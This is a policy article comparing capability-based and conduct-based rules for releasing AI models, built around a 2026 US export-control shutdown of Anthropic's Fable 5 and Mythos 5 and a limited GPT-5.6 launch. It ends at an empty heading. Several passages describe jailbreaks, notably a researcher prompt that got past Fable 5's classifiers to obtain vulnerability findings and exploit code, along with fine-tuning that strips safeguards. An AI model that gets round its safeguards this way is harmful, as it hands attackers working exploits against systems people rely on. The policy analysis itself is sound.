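# Government restrictions on AI model releases: regulating capability or regulating conduct

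## What it means to regulate capability or conduct

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most advanced level of its time. Current ones, such as OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models, write and repair software, analyse documents and work through long tasks with little supervision. Some of these abilities are as useful to criminals as to engineers. Governments therefore have to decide whether to step in when a company releases a model that could do serious damage, or when somebody actually does the damage.

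A capability-based rule applies because of what a model can do, whether or not anyone has misused it. A conduct-based rule applies because of what a person or company does, such as breaking into a computer or failing to report an incident. Many conduct-based rules already cover AI without mentioning it. For example, breaking into a computer is the same crime with or without a model's help.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made an early case for safety duties that begin before anyone knows whether a particular model is dangerous. It therefore defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models (models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that "could" have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. The paper acknowledged that this definition was too imprecise for a regulator to use, and much of the later argument concerns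 how to make it more precise.

### How a model reaches its users

Releasing a model means making it available outside its developer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a range of options, from fully closed models, which no outsider can use, to open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1. Hosted models fall between the two. The developer keeps the model on computers it controls or rents, and users send it requests through an app or an interface for other software. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model, which means training it further for their own purposes. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, which are the numerical parameters learned in training, and anyone with suitable hardware can download and run them.

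A developer can also offer a hosted model to a few trusted partners, such as security firms, before the public gets it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes gated access for researchers and staged release, in which the developer widens access in steps and monitors how people use the model at each step.

A developer can withdraw access to a model only if it hosts the model. Requests then go through machines the developer controls, so it can update its filters, monitor use, cut off a customer or shut the model down, as *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) explains. In June 2026, Anthropic disabled two models for all customers on the day it received a US government order, and it began restoring access within three weeks. Nobody can do the same with weights that thousands of people have copied onto their own machines,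 where they can alter the model and pass it on.

The 2024 *Recommendations* on open-weight models from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, warned that once a capability appears in such a model, removing it from circulation may be impossible, so restrictions work best before release. However, a government has the least evidence of how people will use a model before it is released.

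Hosted access is not fully reversible either. Anthropic reports large-scale attempts to "distill" its models by training competing models on their answers. Shutting down the original model does not affect a model already trained on its answers.

### Capability, safeguard and use

Finding security flaws in software is one capability a model might have. A bank's engineers might use it to repair the bank's systems, while a thief might use it to break into them. Both could type the same request, "Find the flaws in this code."

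A developer may put a filter between a model and its users to block most of the dangerous requests. This safeguard changes what users can reach but leaves the model's underlying ability intact. For example, in June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with classifiers, separate AI systems that look for dangerous requests. When a classifier flags a request about cybersecurity, an older and weaker model answers it instead. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers with the cybersecurity filters lifted. According to Anthropic, all of Fable 5's filters combined, including those for biology and chemistry, were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

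What a model can do depends on whether its filters are on, so anyone who writes a capability-based rule has to specify whether to judge the model with or without them.

Filters also block some harmless requests and let some harmful ones through. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks a band of requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. The company classifies jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards, by how much they unlock. A minor jailbreak gets the model to answer a request from the probably harmless band, a narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviours. Anthropic has an obvious interest in outsiders judging jailbreaks of its models as minor, but the distinction is real, because one can't tell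 much about the danger of a jailbreak without knowing what it unlocked.

Safeguards are weaker in open-weight models. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that fine-tuning can remove the controls inside a model, although controls on an outside platform may survive. People who run the weights on their own machines can leave out the developer's filter, so the answer with the filters off is the one that matters.

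Use comes last. A user who breaks into a hospital's computer using a flaw that the model found has committed a crime, whatever anyone thinks of the model. Whether the developer has also done wrong depends on what the law required of the developer beforehand.

### Trigger and duty

Every rule has a trigger, which is the fact that brings a model, person or company under it, and a duty, which is what the rule then requires or forbids. The choice of trigger does not determine the duty, though people who argue about AI law often treat it as if it did.

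California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers, uses computing power to determine which developers it covers and conduct to determine whether they are in breach. According to *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation, it covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and puts heavier duties on those with revenue above $500 million. Large developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. These duties are procedural, and none of them forbids a release.

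In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) think such a mixture could be a sensible intermediate step, but they would prefer the company itself to be the trigger. Their sample wording covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. Some of the dangers they have in mind, such as a foreign state stealing an algorithmic secret or an employee sabotaging a safety-critical system, do not come from a particular model. They compare AI developers to banks, which US regulators supervise largely as institutions because financial products change so fast, and contrast them with drug makers, whose products regulators approve one at a time.

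A rule can also restrict a model's availability because of its developer's conduct. For example, a legislature could require a developer who conceals an incident to stop offering the model until an inspection is over. Rules triggered by capability, meanwhile, can impose duties well short of a ban. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have an internal policy requiring stronger security and tighter deployment controls for models that cross a capability threshold.

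How accurate a trigger has to be depends on the duty it imposes. Catching a few harmless models creates some unnecessary paperwork if the duty is to publish a document, but if the duty is to withdraw the model, the same error takes a working product away from everyone who relies on it.

### What a regulator must know

Lawmakers can choose from at least six kinds of trigger. One of them, incremental risk, is the harm a model makes possible beyond what other available tools allow.

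| Trigger | What a regulator must know | When it can be known |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | How many operations the training took, and which ones count | Roughly before training, exactly afterwards |
| Measured capability | How the model performs on agreed tests, with safeguards on or off | After training |
| Incremental risk | The same test results, plus what other models and tools can already do | After training, and only until other tools catch up |
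| Size of company | Revenue or research spending, including that of affiliates | At any time, from the accounts |
| Act of a developer | What the developer did or failed to do | After the act |
| Act of a user | Who did what, with what intent and what result | After the act |

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by a working group whose advice shaped SB 53, points out that a developer can hardly follow rules about its training data if it learns only after deployment that the rules apply. The working group also wanted triggers that are easy to measure and that outsiders can check. It cited an earlier AI rule in New York as a warning that many companies may conclude a rule does not cover them if they are left to decide for themselves.

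No trigger does well on all these criteria. Developers can estimate training compute early, but outsiders struggle to verify it. Outsiders can repeat a capability test, but only once the model exists, and experts disagree about which tests to trust. Company size is the easiest to establish and perhaps the least informative. The working group advised against general measures such as head count because a small firm can build a very powerful model (its example was DeepSeek), while a huge firm in another industry may only be experimenting with AI.

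Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that regulating by measured capability also gives developers a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities, since finding one would bring them under the law. This objection is serious wherever regulators depend on developers' own tests, but weaker where a government runs its own.

Assessing incremental risk requires the most knowledge, because the regulator must understand both the model under review and the rest of the field. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, doubts that the relevant agencies have that expertise. He expects that they will therefore tend towards the simpler test of whether a model has a sensitive capability at all, which nearly every frontier model could fail.

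### Computing power as a stand-in for capability

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Lawmakers had good reasons to choose it as a proxy for capability. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) observes that models trained with more compute tend to score higher on standard tests. Developers also budget for compute in advance, and there are fairly well-established methods for counting it. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶.

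The proxy fails in several ways, most seriously because models now gain much of their ability outside the main training run. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem before answering and does better when it spends more computation on this. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan judge that o1-mini almost certainly fell below the 10²⁶ line in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed that same month. Ansari gives an illustrative estimate that a capability needing 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10²⁴ in one that makes many attempts. Software that gives a model tools and a lasting memory also adds ability that a count of training operations doesn't measure.

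It is also hard to decide what computation to include in a model's training total. Developers increasingly train models on text that other models have generated, and it is unclear whether the computation used to generate that text should count. The same question arises when a run crashes and restarts from an earlier point. SB 53 includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in the total, but its definition does not mention generated data.

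Regulators mostly have to rely on developers' own figures for training compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds no independent technical check on reported figures in any of the three jurisdictions it compares. When developers publish no details, Epoch AI sometimes estimates a model's training compute from its test scores. This may be reasonable for research, but using the estimate for regulation is circular, because compute is meant to be a proxy for the ability that those scores measure.

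A fixed compute threshold also covers more models every year. Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates at or above 10²⁵ operations. For a threshold of 10²⁶, its central projection from May 2025 was about 30 notable models by the start of 2027 (range roughly 10 to 80) and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged the European Commission to update its 2023 threshold, and that the Commission had not committed to doing so. Raising the threshold would reduce the number of models covered, but it would also exempt more of the small, efficient models.

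Compute also does not indicate what safeguards a model has or who has access to it. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so a compute threshold covers both or neither, even though Fable 5 was released to the public with filters and Mythos 5 to selected defenders without them.

For these reasons, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* concludes that training compute, if lawmakers use it at all, may work best as a simple first filter to find models that deserve a closer look. NTIA had reached much the same view a year earlier. The EU's law already allows this approach, since the regulator may also consider test results and a model's number of users. But a first filter is useful only if the closer look is reliable, and that look means measuring capability directly.

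In June 2026, the US government ordered a block on foreign access to Anthropic's top models. The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* describes this as, by several accounts, the first export control on specific AI models. The government acted on what the models could do, although nobody had found a user or developer in breach of any rule. Hoefer points out that no published standard specified which test results should lead to which restrictions. Should a dangerous capability be enough for a government to restrict a model, or must it also show that the model adds to what other tools allow, or that somebody has done something wrong?

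## How the US government restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

### From Mythos Preview to a signed order

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the software at the core of most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

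Anthropic restricted this model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers had a comparable tool. It hoped to offer models of this class to everyone once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous answers. At this stage the restriction was Anthropic's own choice, although the company was already discussing the model's abilities with US officials.

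Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was one of the first in the administration to raise the alarm about Mythos, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), and he helped push through an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. The first attempt, a May draft that Gizmodo obtained, would have set up a voluntary arrangement for companies to give the government access to frontier models up to 90 days before wider release. The White House invited the leaders of five AI companies to a signing on May 21 but cancelled it about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already flying in, according to Lawfare. President Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and, CyberScoop reported, worried that it could hurt American companies competing with China. Politico reported, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), that Elon Musk, Mark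 Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks had opposed the draft and OpenAI had supported it.

Trump signed a revised version on June 2. It cut the review period from 90 days to 30 (Semafor, *Trump signs AI order after delay*, 2026).

### Executive Order 14409

The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) is mostly about defending computer systems, but Section 3 covers the release of models. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days, until August 1, to work out a procedure with other agencies.

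The agencies had to develop a classified set of tests for "advanced cyber capabilities" and choose a threshold. The director of the NSA, after consulting the national cyber director and other officials, would then decide which models had crossed it. The order calls these "covered frontier models". The trigger is based on capability, but it is narrow, since a model dangerous only in biology would not meet it. The order contains no numerical threshold or list of tests, and because the benchmark is classified, developers learn their results only "as appropriate". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the missing definition among the matters Congress might want to examine.

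The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer could ask the government whether a model still in development would be covered. The developer could then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and the two would choose together which trusted partners received it early. The public could wait longer than 30 days, although many summaries describe the period as 30 days before public release.

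Under subsection (c), nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. Around the same time, the White House denied in a social media post quoted by King & Spalding that it was conducting any oversight of AI models, saying that such oversight would chill free speech and innovation.

The disclaimer applies only to Section 3, and Section 5 preserves any authority departments already have by law. The order therefore created no new power to license models but left in place any existing power that might serve the same purpose. Under Section 5, the order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court.

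Section 4 takes the conduct-based approach by directing the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under existing criminal laws. For developers of powerful models, the same document only invites them to share those models. The Congressional Research Service warned that this voluntary arrangement could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part. But the government's first intervention under the new policy had little to do with the framework, which the agencies had barely begun to write.

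### The release of Fable 5 and Amazon's report

On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected defenders. The government knew about the release in advance, according to two people close to Anthropic. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites one as saying that Anthropic had told the government about the plan several times and heard no objection. The other told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its deployment, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

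On the evening of Thursday, June 11, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also sells access to its models, called administration officials. Amazon's researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. Anthropic later confirmed that in one case the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Axios reported that at least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening and the next morning.

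The administration and Anthropic gave different accounts of Friday, June 12. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and offered no details. Nolan (2026) reports in *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's* that Sacks, by then a White House adviser on AI, wrote that officials had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Politico's sources said Amodei argued on these calls that the bypass was narrow and left most of the safeguards in place.

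Both accounts agree that the government asked Anthropic to withdraw the model and that Anthropic declined to withdraw it immediately. They differ on how much the officials explained and how much time they allowed, and no public record of the calls settles either point.

### The letter of June 12

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then called Amodei at Trump's direction to say that a letter was on its way. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

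The letter relied on export controls, the rules that restrict the sale or transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that administers these controls, can send one company an "is informed" letter, a notice that it needs a licence for particular exports. It doesn't have to announce the notice or apply the same rule to anyone else. Bloomberg published this one on June 16, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*

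Lutnick's letter required Anthropic, "until further notice", to obtain an individual licence before it exported or transferred either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026, reprinting Bloomberg's reporting). The requirement included deemed exports, which are releases of controlled technology to foreign nationals inside the United States. Anthropic therefore needed a licence even to release the models to its own engineers in San Francisco if they were on temporary visas.

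Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for any breach. Anthropic could apply for licences through a government website, and the requirement would last until BIS sent another letter revising or withdrawing it, as Cyber Security News explains in *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*.

Reuters and Bloomberg, which obtained the letter, described its reasoning differently. Reuters reported that Lutnick pointed to a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Bloomberg reported that he gave no basis for the restrictions beyond the laws he cited, which deal with that kind of risk. Most likely, Lutnick named a danger but gave no facts to support it. Harvard Law Review similarly criticizes him for not explaining which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. There is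 a separate dispute over whether export-control law covers access to a hosted model at all.

The letter on its face allowed Americans to keep using both models, but Anthropic shut them off for everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. By about 10 p.m., users had lost access to Fable 5. Anthropic's older models stayed online.

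A US official later told Axios that Amodei called Lutnick back that night after realising that the letter would in effect force the models offline, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal. If that account is right, the government wanted the worldwide shutdown and used the rule about foreign nationals as the legal means to get it.

In its statement that evening, Anthropic said it would comply but disagreed that a narrow jailbreak justified "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". It added that other public models could find the same flaws without any bypass. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent, fair process set by statute and based on technical facts, but that this action did not follow such a process.

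### How the models came back

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, and its technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on June 15. The day before, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

According to the official who spoke to Axios, Anthropic arrived wanting to show that it had already resolved the problem. The NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models, judged Anthropic's first changes insufficient, so the company made more, including a new classifier aimed at the method in Amazon's report.

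The government restored access to Mythos 5 first. On June 26 Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder and its chief compute officer, that he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use the model, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Under the terms quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex, to those organisations' foreign employees or to its own foreign employees. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". More than 100 US institutions regained access, according to Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

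Fable 5 stayed restricted for four more days, even though it was the version with the filters on. This order makes sense if the government cared mostly about who could use the underlying model. An annex can name a hundred hospitals, banks and security firms, but Fable 5 was for the general public, so only the safeguard that Amazon's researchers had got past kept unknown users from the model's full abilities.

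Lutnick lifted the controls on both models in a letter of June 30. He wrote that he was doing so after Anthropic had agreed to three things, according to DW, which draws on a copy that Reuters saw:

- to detect and address security risks proactively
- to cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
- to report malicious activity to the government

The department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or if Anthropic failed to meet these commitments. Fable 5 became available worldwide again on July 1. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved US organisations while Anthropic and the government discussed adding more partners, some of them abroad.

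The June 30 terms replaced the June 12 controls, which applied because of what two models could do, with commitments about Anthropic's conduct. These commitments also cover models that did not yet exist. The two kinds of rule remain connected, because a failure to report malicious activity could bring back the licence requirement, and users would then lose access to a model because of the developer's conduct.

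Anthropic promised more in its announcement that day than Lutnick's three conditions required. For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it would give designated government partners early access to the model and its safeguards so that they could test both before a broad release. It would also quickly report significant jailbreaks to officials and set aside computing power for government research. Much of this resembles the voluntary framework that the agencies were still writing. The government could reimpose controls if Anthropic broke the narrower promises in the letter.

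### The request to OpenAI

OpenAI launched its GPT-5.6 models to a short list of customers on June 26, the day Mythos 5 partly returned. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and Office of the National Cyber Director had asked it to limit the launch while the administration built its testing framework. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Nobody had reported a jailbreak of the model, and hardly anyone outside OpenAI and the government had used it.

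OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes three models. Sol is the most capable, Terra is cheaper and Luna is the cheapest. On one benchmark for exploiting software flaws, Sol roughly matched Mythos Preview while generating about a third as much text. OpenAI still judged Sol to be below the "Cyber Critical" threshold in its own safety policy. In tests on two web browsers, Sol found bugs and some components of an attack but did not build a complete working attack by itself.

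The limited preview covered all three models, although OpenAI described Terra's performance as competitive with GPT-5.5's, which was already on the market. There may have been a technical reason to include all three, since OpenAI reported that each made strong gains in cyber tasks when given more time to reason. OpenAI did not say whether the government had asked for the preview to cover all three.

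Customers needed the government's clearance to use the model. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report that OpenAI described a process in which it shared names and the government gave feedback. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, went further with his staff, telling them that access required the administration's approval case by case, according to a report by The Information that TechSpot relays. The public announcement mentioned only trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government".

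OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary but said it did not want this kind of process to become "the long-term default", because the process kept the best tools from users, businesses and cyber defenders. OpenAI had agreed to it because it thought this was the best route to a wide release within weeks.

That release came on July 9, after more testing by CAISI and more meetings. Two days earlier, Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* reported that the administration had given OpenAI the green light. A White House official rejected that description, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". To support this, the official cited the clause in the June 2 order that disclaims mandatory licensing.

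This describes the order correctly, but it is hard to reconcile with what other officials said. In June an administration official had told Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos would need to go through the administration. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that companies now knew his agency had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's pathway.

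OpenAI had started working with the administration on GPT-5.6 before Anthropic's models went offline, so fear of the same treatment can't explain all of its cooperation. But by the time OpenAI agreed to the limited launch, it had seen Anthropic lose two products in one evening.

### Competing explanations

Amazon's report is the best-documented reason for the action against Anthropic. Anthropic has confirmed that the report exists and broadly what it contains. Sacks also gave a jailbreak as the reason. He said a "trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had discovered it, but he did not name Amazon. Amazon said only that governments often ask for its views on security risks and that it does not share the details.

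Experts have disputed how serious the finding was. Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the model the kind of questions that ordinary defenders ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. Someone familiar with the government's thinking responded that the real problem was Anthropic's "lack of seriousness", and that the shutdown would not have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

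Kessler told the House committee that the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He said that CAISI, not BIS, was responsible for such assessments, and that other departments had not reviewed the letter because the law did not require it. The official who spoke to Axios said that the government had run its own tests once the issue came up. Neither account describes the tests. Amazon called on Thursday evening and the letter arrived on Friday afternoon, so if officials tested the reported method before acting, they had less than a day to do it.

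Both explanations may be true, with Amazon's call prompting a quick evaluation that led to the letter. Officials knew about the models before June 9 and let the release go ahead, so capability alone does not explain the timing. By June 12 they had new evidence that users could get past Fable 5's safeguards. The jailbreak is a weaker explanation for the ban on Mythos 5, whose cybersecurity filters were already off. Lutnick's stated fear of foreign military intelligence better explains that ban, though he offered no evidence that any of the approved defenders would pass the model on.

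A second explanation is that someone had already misused Fable 5. According to Nolan's summary, Semafor reported that the US government suspected a China-linked group of having used the jailbreak. Semafor relied on unnamed sources and said it was unclear what evidence the government had. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the White House had never raised Chinese access in its talks with the company, which prohibits use of its products from within China. The passages of the June 12 letter that news agencies have reported don't corroborate the story either. They concern a risk that foreign services might obtain the models, which could exist even if none had done so. If evidence for Semafor's report did emerge, the government would have been responding to an act as well as to a capability.

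Critics have also suspected political hostility towards Anthropic, which was already in a dispute with the Pentagon. Earlier in the year the company had refused contract terms that would have let the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful purposes", because it objected to their use in autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In March the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued, as Frenkel and Swanson recount. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said he couldn't tell whether the June letter was "lawfare" against Anthropic or extreme hawkishness about national security. Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute.

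The history shows a motive, but no document shows that it influenced the decision. The request to OpenAI also counts against hostility as the main reason. OpenAI had reportedly supported the administration's May draft and had no comparable quarrel with the Pentagon in these accounts, yet it still had to hold back a model of similar ability two weeks later. Hostility might better explain why OpenAI received a request before its launch while Anthropic received an order with criminal penalties after its own. But that difference might also have arisen because OpenAI agreed to what officials asked and Amodei, by Sacks's account, did not.

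## The case for restricting releases by capability

When the US government restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI in June 2026, nobody had publicly shown that those models had caused serious harm. The main argument for acting that early is that some mistakes can't be undone. It has four steps:

1. Some capabilities would allow very large harm.
2. Once a developer releases a model with such a capability, access spreads faster than defences can adapt.
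3. Nobody can recall a capability that has spread.
4. A government must therefore be able to restrict a model before anyone has shown that it causes harm.

Anderljung and colleagues made an early version of this case in 2023. They expected frontier models to be hard to regulate because dangerous capabilities can appear without warning, users keep finding ways around safeguards, and those capabilities can soon reach criminals and hostile governments. Rules for particular industries, such as electric power, would miss much of this danger because the people most likely to misuse a model work outside those industries.

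Three days after the government's letter to Anthropic, Hoefer restated the argument that "you can't un-export a capability once it has proliferated." A government that waits for proof that a model adds a new danger may act too late. Hoefer thinks critics dismiss this argument too easily, though he doesn't conclude that governments should restrict every capable model.

### How large the harm could be

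Anderljung and colleagues give examples such as a model that lets a non-expert make a new biological weapon and a model whose hacking abilities could cause a catastrophe. The first step of the argument is most convincing for biology, because a vaccine against a new pathogen may take months to develop and distribute.

Software is a harder case, because the ability to find flaws is also the ability to fix them. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge that automated flaw-finding could help defenders more than attackers if defenders fix flaws faster than attackers exploit them. The size of the harm therefore depends heavily on who gets the capability first. Yet the June 2 executive order covers only cyber capabilities, and officials' known concerns about the restricted models mostly involved hacking.

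### How fast capabilities spread

In the early 2020s, training one of the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars but running it cost far less, so many more people could misuse such a model than could build one. Anderljung and colleagues collected examples of how quickly others obtained or reproduced advanced models. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week people had posted them on public websites. Researchers took about two years to publish an equivalent of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's model for predicting protein shapes. About three months after ChatGPT's release, a Stanford team built an imitation for less than $600, although it seems to have fallen short of the original.

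According to the paper, these examples may not be typical. They show how soon other people had the capability, but the argument also depends on how soon defenders adapted, which they don't show.

In a more recent example, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol eleven weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and Sol roughly matched that model on one benchmark. OpenAI had presumably been working on Sol for much longer, so this was probably parallel progress rather than copying. The short gap supports the claim that capabilities spread quickly, but it also suggests that holding back one company's model does little to stop competitors from reaching the same point. Those who would restrict only what a model adds begin their objection here.

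### What a head start gives defenders

Restricting a release can give defenders time. Anthropic's partners had Mythos Preview for about nine weeks before Fable 5's public release, and GPT-5.6's first customers had it 13 days before everyone else.

A few weeks may be enough to find a flaw and write a patch, but the patch protects only the machines it is installed on. A large cloud company can update its own servers quickly, while a hospital that runs old equipment may take months or may find that the manufacturer no longer issues patches. Publishing a patch also gives attackers a clue to the flaw in the old version. A short head start therefore helps most with software that a few capable teams maintain and update centrally. Judging how much it helped in 2026 requires knowing how many flaws the partners fixed in those nine weeks and how many users installed the fixes, not just how many flaws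 the model found.

Anderljung and colleagues compare delaying an open-weight release to the embargo that security researchers observe when they find a software flaw, keeping it secret until the software's maker has a patch. That embargo covers one known flaw, but a model that finds flaws can find more in the patched software, so no single patch makes it safe to release. Anderljung and colleagues would instead wait until the developer can show that the model is safe to deploy, which depends largely on its safeguards.

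Fable 5 followed this pattern, returning after 19 days with a better safeguard. But some defenders lost their head start during the delay because they also lost access to Mythos 5 under the same letter. A restriction meant to give defenders time therefore has to preserve their access to such models.

### Whether a hosted model can be recalled

The third step of the argument is clearly true of open-weight models. The shutdown of Fable 5 showed that it is much less true of hosted ones.

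After a shutdown, users still have any working attack code the model gave them, and competitors still have any models they trained on its answers. Thieves may also have stolen the weights, but as Anderljung and colleagues point out, thieves can steal a model before its developer deploys it, so blocking the release wouldn't remove that risk.

How much misuse gets through depends on how long the model is available and to whom. Fable 5 was public for three days. If the main worry is thousands of small attacks, a government that can shut a model down quickly gets most of the benefit of blocking its release. But if a single successful use could cause a catastrophe, as with a biological weapon, three days may be far too long.

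Irreversibility is therefore a strong reason to review open-weight models before release, and a reason to review hosted models with the most extreme capabilities. For other hosted models, it mainly supports giving the government power to shut them down. The US interventions of June 2026 all concerned the cyber capabilities of hosted models, where the argument is weakest.

### Acting before anyone has shown harm

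The last step relies on the fact that a government can end a mistaken delay but can't get weights back after mistakenly allowing their publication. Punishing a developer or making it pay damages after a disaster doesn't undo the disaster either.

This asymmetry exists, but delay can also cause irreversible harm, such as a break-in that a defender would have prevented with the model. If a small chance of disaster were always enough to justify a restriction, a government could block nearly any frontier model. The argument therefore requires minimum thresholds for both the likelihood and the size of the harm, which irreversibility alone doesn't provide.

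Testing before release also cannot reveal everything a model can do. Anderljung and colleagues quote Amodei as saying that a developer has to deploy a model to a million people before it discovers some of the model's abilities. For example, users had improved models' answers just by asking them to reason step by step. The paper therefore recommends repeating the risk assessment when new information appears after release. A government that took this advice would need a power that lasts as long as the model is in use.

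### Leaving the decision to the executive

People who accept the argument still disagree about who should hold the power and under what rules. One version leaves the decision to the president and his officials. Its main attraction is speed. For example, Anthropic received its letter about a day after Amazon's call. Secrecy is another attraction, because the evidence may come from intelligence sources and a published test might show foreign governments what American models can do. The June 2 order's classified benchmark is based on the same reasoning.

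In practice the administration has taken this approach, although it describes its arrangements with developers as voluntary. According to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, the administration reportedly finished the framework in early August, as the order required, and declined to publish it. The center accepts that a government may need to restrict a model for national security, and even that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It objects that outsiders cannot tell a legitimate restriction from an abusive one.

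The think tank describes hypothetical abuses. Officials could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out its Democratic counterpart. They could hold back one company's model while clearing one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested, or demand changes to a model's answers before allowing its release. The think tank gives no evidence that any of this has happened, but the objection doesn't depend on such evidence, because under secret rules the public might never learn of the abuses.

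### Putting the power in a statute

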